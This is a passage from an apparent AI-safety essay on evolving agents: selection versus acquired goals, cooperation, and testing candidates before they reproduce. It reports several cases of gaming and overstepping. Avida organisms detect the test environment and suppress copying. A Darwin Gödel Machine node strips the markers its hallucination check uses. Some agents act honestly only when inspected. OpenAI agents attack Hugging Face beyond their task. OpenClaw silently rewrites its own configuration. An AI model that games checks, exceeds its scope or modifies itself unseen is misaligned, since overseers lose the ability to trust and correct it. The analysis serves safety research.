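Pope is right that the size of the gap depends on how the search works. But his reply is least reassuring for a designer who uses team B's or team C's method, because these searches shape learners and then leave each one to acquire its own values. They resemble human evolution much more than ordinary gradient training does. Direct gradient training does not remove the problem either, since the mice that learned to run to the corner instead of the cheese were trained by gradients, without an evolved reward.

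The analogy is also weaker for coding agents because a language model may be able to work out how its grader scores it, whereas our ancestors had no idea what decided their reproduction. By Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning, such an agent needs intermediate desires less, and selection may favour one that pursues the score directly. That would close the gap between the selection criterion and the acquired goal, but not the gap between the criterion and what the designer wanted.

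Ecoffet and colleagues see the human gap as largely fortunate and trace it to reason. In their account, reason first spread because it helped people survive, and people later used it to question their own desires and build institutions around other aims. They think this is in tension with the usual aim of safety research, which is to tie an AI system closely to its objective.

This gives little guidance as a design principle. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that a very capable agent could understand that its goal is trivial and still pursue it, so reasoning ability alone does not lead to better values. People also rely on desires they already have, such as sympathy and curiosity, when they question their other desires. An agent with different inner rewards might reflect just as carefully and adopt goals its designer would hate. A designer could try to evolve agents that can revise their goals,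 but would still have to influence which new goals they choose.

### Searching for the learning rule

Team C's method has recently produced strong results. Reinforcement learning usually relies on update rules that researchers wrote by hand. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Singh, let a search find one instead and described the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*, under the title *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. It works like this:

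1. Many agents play many different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy and several predictions. Some predictions have a standard meaning, such as how much reward an action will bring. Others are lists of numbers to which the researchers gave no meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards and its own outputs. It then sets targets for the policy and for the predictions without a set meaning.
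3. The agent's network changes to match those targets more closely.
4. The researchers calculate how a change to the meta-network would have affected the rewards the agents earned after such updates, and adjust it in the direction that would have increased them.

The trained meta-network is the learning rule. The outer loop uses gradients instead of mutation and selection, but its search is still over learning rules rather than behaviors.

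The rule that the team found on 57 Atari games reached a typical score of 13.86 on those games, where 1 is human performance. This beat the hand-designed methods, including DeepMind's own MuZero, and the search needed only about 600 million steps per game. The rule also beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that were not part of the search. A version found on 103 environments did better on several other unfamiliar tasks, so a wider range of environments seems to produce a more general rule.

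The predictions without a set meaning look like a promising place to search for goals. Some rose shortly before a large reward or before the agent's policy became more or less certain. The predictions also contained information about these events that the agent's ordinary predictions lacked. The meta-network used predictions about later moments to set targets for earlier ones, and performance fell when it was prevented from doing so.

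But an agent can predict an outcome without pursuing it. A number that rises before a large reward could also rise before a large loss, and it would be just as useful for learning. Most of what a DiscoRL agent pursues comes from the rewards in its game, which the meta-network takes as input. If the designer changes those rewards, the same rule will train an agent that pursues something else.

A learning rule could still favour some goals over others. If most of the games in the search rewarded exploration, the rule might produce agents that explore regardless of their reward, much like the bird that searched for novelty. A designer could check for this by using the same rule to train agents on several unrelated rewards and looking for anything they all pursue. The designer could also test whether a particular prediction affects an agent's goal by altering that prediction during training and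 seeing whether the finished agent pursues something different.

A search can also influence learning through the network's starting weights. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes networks that inherit weights as if they were genes and also learn by gradient descent, and reports that this speeds up learning considerably. Brown and Young's maze networks kept preferences from their earlier training, so an agent might inherit a goal through its weights even if its reward function doesn't include that goal.

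### A separate, frozen reward

Given these difficulties, a designer might put the reward in a separate module that the search cannot change. The search could still evolve the agent's senses, habits and learning rule. For the vacuum cleaner, the module might add points for dirt removed from the floor and subtract points for breakages.

The main advantage is that mutation can't erode the module the way it eroded the creatures' evaluations of food, and selection can't replace it with something that scores better. The agent can still adapt because its behaviour can change. In another of Shkolnikov's worlds, the left and right food sensors were swapped halfway through. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, while a population that kept evolving recovered. That test froze the behaviour and not the reward, so it supports fixing an agent's goal while letting its behaviour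 change.

There is some evidence that learning from a fixed reward can work well. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) notes that when agents evolve together, each one's behaviour changes what is fit for the others, so an evolved inner reward has to keep adapting. The paper instead gave agents a fixed reward for the survival and reproduction of their genes. In two simple simulated worlds, these agents survived and reproduced better than agents from a leading evolutionary algorithm. However, this reward matched the selection criterion, and selection will work against a fixed goal that doesn't.

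Freezing also has a cost, as the bird shows. Fixing its reward at one point per worm would have cut its catch from 409 worms to one. A possible compromise is to freeze the main reward and let the search add "shaping" rewards, which provably leave the best policy unchanged. A shaping reward gives each state s a value Φ(s) and pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over a long life the total is

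Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀),

because every term except the first cancels. The agent can't change its starting state, so the additions can't affect which policy is best. They can make learning faster. But Singh and colleagues point out that the same property makes them useless to the bird, which needs a lasting change in what it tries to do.

A looser compromise is to let the search add any bonus between 0 and b per step. An agent can gain at most b/(1 − γ) from these bonuses over its life, so one that learns perfectly would never give up more of the main reward than that to get them. With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the limit is one point, or one gram of dirt for a vacuum cleaner that earns a point per gram. The bird's best reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, so a limit this strict would have ruled it out. A designer may have to choose between an agent that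 performs well and one whose reward is easy to vouch for.

A more serious objection is that freezing the module doesn't freeze the goal, because the search can change everything around it. Suppose the module penalises broken vases but selection counts only dirt. Mutations would spread if they made the robot learn more slowly from penalties or blurred the camera image whenever a vase fell. Or the robots could inherit their habits and stop depending on the reward, as Ackley and Littman's creatures seem to have done with food. To prevent this, the designer would also have to protect the sensors that feed the module and the strength of its effect on learning. It would help even more to count the module's score when deciding which agents reproduce, so that selection and the reward favour the same behaviour.

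The module also has to be simple enough to inspect. Two weights are easy to read, but a reward that recognises honesty would probably need a large neural network, which would be about as hard to understand as the agent itself. Readable designs don't have to perform worse, at least in simple worlds. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested populations in which short lists of soft if-then rules replaced both of the creatures' networks. These populations survived for an average of 1,277 steps, about 200 more than those with neural networks. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo did not test whether people could read a creature's goals from the rules.

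Even a designer who understands the module may choose its contents badly. *Artificial Evolution*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, recounts how Ackley edited the genes of some well-adapted creatures so they could use resources they had been missing. Individually, the edited creatures did better than any before them, but their populations stayed small, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations. It therefore makes sense to freeze the module during the search but let the designer correct it between runs.

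Before relying on such a module, the designer should check that it still controls what the agents learn. One way is to copy an evolved agent many times, reverse one term of the module in half of the copies, and let them all learn in a new environment. For example, if the copies with a reversed penalty for breakages are just as careful with vases as the others, their carefulness comes from somewhere else in the agent, where the search can change it.

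## Setting who competes with whom

When agents share an environment, each agent's score depends partly on the others, so selection can favour a goal because of its effect on other agents. Suppose ten robot vacuum cleaners clean a building together, and each can flash a light when it finds a dirty room. Flashing brings help and the building gets clean sooner, but the robot that flashed ends up with less dirt in its own bag. Whether flashing spreads depends on whether the designer breeds from the robots with the fullest bags or the teams with the cleanest buildings, and on whether the robots in a building are copies of one another. The designer can change either of these without changing the task or how dirt is weighed.

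### When helping can spread

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours an act that costs the agent performing it. A heritable tendency to help spreads if

rb > c.

Here c is the number of offspring a helper gives up, b is the number that others gain, and r is the relatedness between the helper and those others. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipients are to share the tendency to help than random members of the population. It is 1 between copies and 0 between random members.

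The rule follows from the selection term of the Price equation. Let z be 1 for agents that help and 0 for the rest, and let y be the share of helpers among the agents whose help reaches a given agent. If costs and benefits simply add up, an agent leaves w = w₀ − cz + by offspring, and

Cov(w, z) = −c Var(z) + b Cov(y, z) = (rb − c) Var(z),

where r = Cov(y, z)/Var(z). The sign of rb − c therefore decides whether selection makes helpers more or less common.

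For groups of equal size, the same covariance splits into selection between groups and selection within them:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov_within(w, z)],

where W and Z are the group averages of w and z. Take 20 agents in two teams of ten, and let half of the 20 be helpers. Every agent leaves one offspring plus the share of helpers in its team, and helpers leave 0.2 fewer. So b is 1, spread over the whole team including the helper, and c is 0.2.

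| Helpers in each team | r | Between teams | Within teams | Helpers in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | −3.6 points | 46.4% |
| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | +5.1 points | −2.3 points | 52.9% |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | +14.3 points | 0 | 64.3% |

With eight helpers in one team and two in the other, the helpers' share falls inside both teams, from 80% to 78% and from 20% to 17%. Their share of the two teams combined still rises, because the team with more helpers leaves 16.4 offspring and the other leaves 11.6. In this example r is the share of the variance in helping that lies between the teams, and under Hamilton's rule helping breaks even when r is 0.2.

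Biologists still argue about whether the two ways of counting are always equivalent. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a review of the dispute, describes it as partly philosophical and predicts that the two approaches will continue to largely overlap. A designer can use whichever is easier to measure.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Groups of eight pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept a reward c or gave the other seven a reward b to split. The researchers set relatedness, r, by varying how many robots in a group were copies of each other. Eight copies of one robot gave an r of 1, and seven copies plus one different robot gave about 0.75. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to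 b, and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations under each combination. Robots reproduced in proportion to their individual scores.

Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted and ended up very different across populations. The rule held even though many single mutations had large effects, while the usual derivations assume small ones. But the researchers chose b and c, and the value of a gift didn't depend on what other robots did. In most tasks a designer wouldn't know b or c, and both would change as the agents evolved.

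### Honest, deceptive and hidden signals

Communication is a useful test because the same signal can help or mislead. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only up close. Robots gained points near food and lost points near poison. They could also emit blue light without losing points. Only eight of the ten robots in a colony could feed at once, so attracting others to the food reduced a robot's own chance to feed.

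The researchers evolved 100 colonies for 500 generations under four arrangements, with 20 runs of each. Colonies consisted of either copies of one robot or unrelated robots, and parents were either the best 20% of robots or robots from the best 20% of colonies.

| Colony members | Parents chosen by | Signals that evolved | Score compared with colonies without lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Colony score | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Higher |
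| Copies | Individual score | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Strangers | Colony score | Near food or near poison | Higher |
| Strangers | Individual score | Away from the food | Lower |

Unrelated robots selected on their individual scores lit up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 runs they tended to move towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots flashed at random, and that most of the light came from near the food because robots gathered there. On this account, selection then favoured robots that followed the light, which gave an advantage to robots that lit up elsewhere. The robots' networks had only 30 connections, so "deceptive" describes the effect of the signal and implies no intention.

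A sequel, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), followed competing strangers more closely. The information in the blue light peaked at generation 16, then fell as robots stopped shining it near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never shone it near food, but 11.2% still did more than half the time. The light never became worthless as a signal because, as it became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so shining it near food did less harm and the pressure to conceal weakened. If a designer saw some agents still reporting honestly and began to rely on their reports, that pressure could return.

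Populations could also settle on an inferior system of cooperative signalling. Among copies selected by colony score, signalling near food earned an average of 259.6 points and signalling near poison 197.0, but no run switched from one to the other in the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have broken the communication. A designer who finds a population stuck with the inferior system may do better to restart the search than to wait for it to improve.

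### Scoring the cage instead of the hen

Breeders have run the same comparison with living animals. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, and a hen can lay well partly through behavior that harms her cage-mates. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, with most of the drop by the third. The final rate was close to the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer.

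The unselected hens in that comparison had no cage-mates, so it doesn't show how they would have fared in shared cages. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) describes a later test that put three lines of the same stock in 12-bird cages. By 58 weeks of age, 20% of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54% of the unselected line and 89% of a commercial line that breeders had continued to select for productivity in single-bird cages. The researchers left the birds' beaks untrimmed and the lights at full strength, so pecking was unrestrained. Commercial farms limit it with beak trimming and dim light.

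The commercial hens were the most productive of the three lines when each bird was caged alone. Similarly, a designer who tests agents one at a time could rank the most harmful lineage first.

Changing an animal's companions can change what selection produces, even when the selection method stays the same. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel's *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013) compares two lines of quail selected for weight by the same statistical method. One line lived in cages of 16 half-siblings and the other in cages of birds from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection among the relatives and by 0.13 grams among the others. Mortality was 6.6% among the relatives and 8.5% among the others. Genes that make a bird aggressive towards its relatives reduce the weight of birds that carry the same genes, so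 selecting for weight also selects against aggression.

In the quail data, small effects on others also added up. Inherited differences in a bird's effect on its own weight had a standard deviation of about 5 grams, compared with only about 1 gram for its effect on any one cage-mate. But each bird had 15 cage-mates, so its total effect on them had a standard deviation of about 15 grams. Muir and colleagues calculate that giving the group's performance a fifth of the weighting in selection would have been nearly as good as the best possible mixture. They recommend a mixture because selecting whole families leaves few families to breed from, which leads to inbreeding.

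Breeders can also score an animal by

d + (n − 1)s,

where d is its effect on its own result, s is its effect on each companion, and n is the size of the group. An agent that adds 5 points to its own score and takes 1 point from each of nine teammates would get −4. In an earlier quail experiment, which *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes, selecting on d alone produced no gain in weight and raised mortality, while selecting on the combined value increased weight. The gain was smaller than theory predicted, probably because the estimates of s were poor. A designer working in simulation could measure s more accurately by rerunning a team with one member replaced.

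### Free riders, copies and migration

Sharing a reward can undo cooperation if individuals still compete for reproduction. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, evolved teams of ten robots that collected small tokens, which one robot could push, and large ones, which needed two. The robots in a team were unrelated, and they were selected for reproduction by their individual scores. For 300 generations, each of the two robots that carried a large token earned five points. The robots evolved to collect a larger proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones.

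The researchers then paid one point to every team member for each large token, so a large token was still worth ten points in total. A robot that collected only small tokens now got as much from the large ones as the robots that carried them. By generation 500 the robots, each following its incentives, were collecting mostly small tokens, and the total team score had dropped.

Selecting whole teams removes the advantage of such free riders, but it is inefficient when teammates are strangers, because a poor robot can reproduce thanks to good teammates and a good robot can be lost with a bad team. Waibel and colleagues found this inefficiency in all three tasks they tried. Teams of copies did best whenever the task needed cooperation, scoring up to 70% higher than teams of strangers. For copies, selecting individual robots or whole teams made no detectable difference, since teammates have the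 same genes.

Using copies has disadvantages too. A population of 1,000 robots in teams of ten contains 1,000 variants if they are all strangers, but only 100 if each team consists of copies. The experiments also didn't test copies on tasks that reward specialised roles. Copies share the same blind spots, so one is a poor check on another. An agent that evolved only among copies has also never met a cheat, so it may be just as generous to cheats as to copies unless it can recognise copies of itself.

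Mixing members between teams can also turn selection against helping. In the earlier example with eight helpers in one team and two in the other, if one helper changes places with one non-helper, the teams have seven and three helpers, r falls from 0.36 to 0.16, and helpers become less common overall. According to Muir and colleagues, group selection works best when groups are small and closely related, rarely exchange members, and leave no survivors when they fail. But POET spread useful skills by moving walkers between courses. One compromise is to replace a failed team with altered copies of a whole successful team, which spreads its skills without letting free riders move in on their own.

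Group size also matters when language models write the strategies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated the evolution of such strategies in three games. With groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. With groups of four, selection between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of them.

The choice of model can matter more than who competes with whom. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of a group of agents survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5, and fell among those built on GPT-4o. The design can't separate the effect of selection from a bias in the strategies that newcomers wrote, so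 some of these changes may belong in the transmission term of the Price equation.

### Cooperation at outsiders' expense

Hamilton's rule counts only the offspring of agents in the population. People have no offspring there, so a benefit to them has no effect on selection unless the designer includes it in the score. Suppose a team of identical vacuum cleaners gets its building spotless by sweeping the dirt into the building next door. It will outscore a team that carries the dirt to a bin, and the better its members cooperate, the more dirt the neighbours get. Muir's hens served the farmer because Muir selected partly for egg production, not because hens that stopped pecking their sisters had also come to care about farmers.

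Cooperation of this kind between agents has already harmed others. In 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used an improvised message board to exchange credentials and exploits. One agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it. Another called the attack unethical and refused to take part. Nobody had bred these agents for teamwork, so the incident is not evidence about group selection.

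Adding competition between groups may make relations between them worse. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) models groups that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other while their members play it among themselves. In this game, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Without spatial structure, selection works against cooperation at both levels, but cooperation could persist in a spatially structured population as long as selection acted locally. A designer who wants agents to treat other teams well therefore has to include that treatment in the score.

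### Policing by other agents

Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether agents could keep one another helpful to people even when this leaves them with fewer offspring. In his simulation, 100 farms grow either barley or hops, and each needs a partner with the other crop to make beer. A language model runs each farm according to a constitution, a short list of written principles. The model reads the potential partner's constitution, decides whether to trade, and then decides how much beer to send to people. The rest goes into expanding the farm.

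In every round, 40 farms die and are replaced by copies of existing farms. A farm's chance of being copied is proportional to the beer it invested in expansion. Each farm also revises its constitution, with a 25% chance of completely rewriting one principle. Chassang ran each of four starting constitutions ten times for 100 rounds. All four required farms to send people at least half of their beer, though the last one lowered this to 30% when the partner made no commitment to share.

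| Rule about partners | Beer sent to people | Share of all beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share | 3,412 | 21.6% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76% |
| Same rules, relaxed when sharing is rare | 4,334 | 33.0% | 77% |

Sharing doesn't spread on its own at any value of r, because it gives no farm any offspring. Policing can make sharing advantageous by giving farms that share more partners. But in Chassang's mathematical model, refusing partners who don't share is not enough. While everyone shares, a farm that shares but trades with anyone does as well as one that polices. Such farms can become common, and selfish farms then find partners among them. The stricter rule prevents this by also refusing farms that share but trade with anyone, so a rare mutant of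 any kind has almost nobody to trade with.

The stricter rule fails when mutants are no longer rare. Let u be the share of selfish farms and s the share of beer that the enforcers send to people. Each type can trade only with its own kind, so selfish farms expand in proportion to u and enforcers in proportion to (1 − s)(1 − u). Selfish farms have the advantage once

u > (1 − s)/(2 − s),

which is one third when s is a half. Enforcers would need two thirds of the population to win it back. With ten farms, a single selfish mutant takes over a population of enforcers with a probability of 2.6%, while a single enforcer takes over a selfish population with a probability of 0.005%. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the enforcers would be in charge only about 0.2% of the time.

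This is why Chassang relaxed the rules in the last constitution. In the mathematical version, these "pragmatic" enforcers share nothing and trade with everyone while they are a minority, so selfish farms can't outgrow them. They start to share and exclude others only once they hold a large majority. With suitable thresholds, the population in a model with just these two types and very rare mutations spends at least half its time with everyone sharing. But people get nothing from these farms when selfish farms dominate, and a pragmatic enforcer would look the same as a selfish one in a test among selfish agents.

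In the simulations, alignment declined under all four constitutions. With the first three, farms were sending people only about 6% of their beer by the last 20 rounds. Revisions usually eroded the principles gradually, by making them weaker or conditional or by replacing them with advice about growth and seeds. Chassang points out that there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it, so mutation adds to the pressure from selection. Farms also kept refusing trades after most of the sharing had stopped. The strictest constitution cut total beer production by 23% compared with trading freely, and delivered hardly any more beer to people than the simpler ban on partners who don't share.

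The results depend on strong assumptions. Farms can read their partners' real constitutions, whereas an actual agent might publish one set of principles and act on another. Production is spread over many farms that need each other, and refusing to trade would have little effect on an agent that could make beer alone. Resources translate directly into copies, and people never intervene after writing the first constitutions. The rapid turnover was meant to save computation, so the number of rounds before alignment collapsed doesn't show how long it would last elsewhere.

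A designer who still controls reproduction could give new farms to the farms that send the most beer to people, which is simpler than policing. Sharing would then spread without any trade restrictions, as long as the designer could measure the deliveries correctly.

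## Testing and inspecting candidates before they reproduce

A designer can test candidates and let only those that pass reproduce. Charles Ofria tried this in Avida, in a case from Lehman and colleagues' collection. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand frequent mutations. But organisms that performed logic functions also copied themselves faster, which obscured this effect, so he tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, tested the mutant in a separate environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

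Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to reproduce, and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the functions only some of the time. An organism that performs a function half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test, and if it passes, it and its descendants gain some of the extra speed.

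Adding more tests makes such behaviour rarer without eliminating it. Suppose an organism performs the function with probability p, gains speed in proportion to p, and has to pass k independent tests. Its expected gain is then proportional to

p(1 − p)^k,

which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). With one test, the best strategy is to perform the function half the time. With nine tests it is to perform it a tenth of the time, and an organism that does so still passes all nine with a probability of 39%.

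The method that finally worked tracked copying rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-reproduced its ancestors.

### How a test changes what selection favours

If an agent passes a test with probability s and would then leave n offspring, it leaves sn offspring on average. Selection therefore favours anything that raises s, including tricks that work only in the test. Avida's organisms evolved such tricks without any awareness of being tested. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 passed its hallucination check by removing the markers that the check relied on. Harris finds a similar pressure towards deception in a model of AI systems that design their successors.

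Suppose 100 of 1,000 coding agents exploit their grader, and five of those 100 behave honestly whenever a task looks like an inspection. Inspecting the agents before they reproduce removes the other 95 and cuts the exploiters' share from 10% to about 0.6%, but the inspection can't detect any of the remaining exploiters. If exploiters have 50% more offspring, as in the earlier example, they become the majority after 13 rounds of reproduction instead of six, and every agent would pass the inspection throughout those rounds.

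### A simulation of beliefs that pass tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated population of AI models. Each model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has a test signal, which measures how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value to the world. A belief is "deceptive" if its signal is positive and its true value is negative.

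In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, and their correlation is ρ. Each test question activates a random subset of beliefs, and a model's score F is based on the average signal of its activated beliefs. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the strength of selection. If one model scores 0.1 more than another, it is about 11% more likely to become a parent when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

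Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

This is 25% when the signal is uncorrelated with true value (ρ = 0), about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. At ρ = 0, the final share averaged 34.7%, because selection favoured beliefs with positive signals and half of those were harmful. The final share fell steadily to zero as ρ rose to 1, while the average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40.

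The final test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the value of ρ, so a designer who saw only the scores could not have told a worthless test from a perfect one. The final share of deceptive beliefs also stayed between 19% and 21% however strong the selection was. Stronger selection mostly made populations settle sooner, because without mutation the only models available were those in the starting population.

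A second version drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs had high signals and high values, neutral ones were low on both, and deceptive ones had the same average signal as benign ones but a negative average value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The second figure also includes beliefs from the other clusters that happened to have a positive signal and a negative value, so part of the apparent increase was present from the start. The average true value fell to about zero when the deceptive cluster supplied 30% of the beliefs.

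Mutation gave selection more variation to act on, which raised the average final score at β = 15 from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, the average true value was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058).

Eicher then compared several remedies with an unchanged baseline:

- Improving the evaluators, by raising the correlation between signal and value over time, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered test scores, and its benefit to true value was borderline.
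- Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change test scores, and it lowered true value by 0.06.
- Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no significant change in test scores.

Eicher explains the combined result by saying that mutation supplies new beliefs, changing tests add new pressure, and better evaluators direct that pressure correctly. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test the remedies in pairs, so they can't show which ones were needed. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, which is the hardest part in practice.

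The model leaves out much of what makes deception dangerous. Beliefs don't interact, their values mostly stay fixed, and all evaluators are alike. Several mildly good beliefs can offset a catastrophic one. Each belief has a fixed signal, so an AI model can't recognise a test and change its behaviour the way Avida's organisms did. Eicher suggests a version in which AI models choose beliefs to score well, which would probably be harder to control.

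### Inspecting how a candidate works

Inspecting a candidate's internal workings might reveal behaviour that it doesn't show in a test. This is how Ellefsen and colleagues caught the networks that simply alternated between eating and not eating. But those networks were tiny, and a search might produce designs that nobody can interpret.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence against this worry. Kumar and colleagues studied pictures from Picbreeder, each drawn by a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. The site's users chose which pictures to breed without any fixed target. Picbreeder's algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

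These networks are unusually easy to inspect, because a researcher can run every pixel through them and plot each neuron's activity as a picture. Kumar and colleagues took a network that draws a skull and rearranged it into layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two images looked identical.

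The networks were very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network was a patchwork that became symmetric only at the output. Varying some single weights in the evolved network made the mouth open or an eye wink, while varying weights in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways. The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures.

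Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it represents one regularity in several unrelated places, and "entangled" because it mixes things that should be separate. Both would make it harder to inspect an agent's goal. If a robot vacuum cleaner has one mechanism for avoiding breakages, an inspector can examine it once. But if it has separate mechanisms for vases, lamps and glasses, the inspector has to examine all three, because the one for vases could be sound even if the others are not.

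The proposed explanation is the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before they looked like a skull, and later descendants built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, so nothing pushed it to learn symmetry first. Woolley and Stanley had raised the same issue in 2011 in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. They used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that pursuing a fixed target contributes to the disorder even when the search is evolutionary.

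### Beyond small image networks

It is unclear how far this result extends to other searches. Picbreeder's users were people, who tend to like symmetry and recognisable objects, so they may have selected for orderly networks without knowing it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced the users with AI models that can interpret images. One run produced a skull, which mostly still looked like a skull after small changes to its network's weights. This network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but it had no clean controls for features such as the mouth or eyes. The comparison is rough because the skulls were different.

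Earle and colleagues also found that when they gave the AI users 1,000 different personalities, 10% to 20% of the resulting archive consisted of noisy grey patterns that people could not interpret. This setup nevertheless scored highest for variety of meaning. The researchers suspect that the patterns exploited weaknesses in the models' perception. An automated search could therefore produce designs that make sense only to its AI judges.

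Open-ended search may also be unnecessary for producing organised networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its remaining weights and retrained it with gradient descent. The retrained network was partly organised. They also measured organisation by changing one weight at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. The share of weights that could be changed without losing the object peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture. It also depended on how many connections remained and which ones.

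Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. While one network learned to draw a butterfly, a second was trained to compress the activity of each of the first network's neurons across all 65,536 pixels into two numbers and then reconstruct it. Training penalised the first network for reconstruction errors, which encouraged regular patterns, and its internal organisation became visibly more orderly. The method also helped a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learn division in modular arithmetic. The transformer began to solve unseen problems in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with only a standard penalty on large weights.

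None of these studies tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. An orderly network may be easier to read, but a robot that tracks dark specks could have just as orderly a network as one that tracks dirt. Large models are harder to judge. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils and pens but failed when the same numbers referred to chickens and ducks. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean that it had learned one general method or that it had separate methods covering more cases.

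Even a good method of inspection becomes a test that agents can evolve to pass once the search uses it to choose which agents reproduce. If a search rewards networks for looking orderly, selection will also favour any harmful mechanism that looks orderly. It seems wise to keep at least one method of inspection out of the selection criterion and use it to check the others.

### When a test result expires

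Approving an agent says little about descendants that differ from it. Sheth and colleagues put this formally. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer expects from an artefact A, given everything the system has produced up to time t. Approval at time t fails to cover the future if there are later times t′ and t*, with t < t′ < t*, such that

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable risk. In this formula the observer at least expects the later artefact to be harmful. It does not cover the worse case in which the observer wrongly expects the artefact to be safe because it is unlike anything seen before.

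Agents that modify themselves can change after they have been approved, even if they never reproduce. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, an autonomous AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

How long approval of a candidate remains valid for its descendants depends on how often offspring lose the approved trait. If 1% lose it each generation, half of the descendants will lack it after 69 generations, or sooner if losing it leads to more offspring. Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how novel or complex each artefact can be compared with the last. This would give evaluators time to keep up, provided the limit applies to changes in behaviour and not just to the size of an edit.

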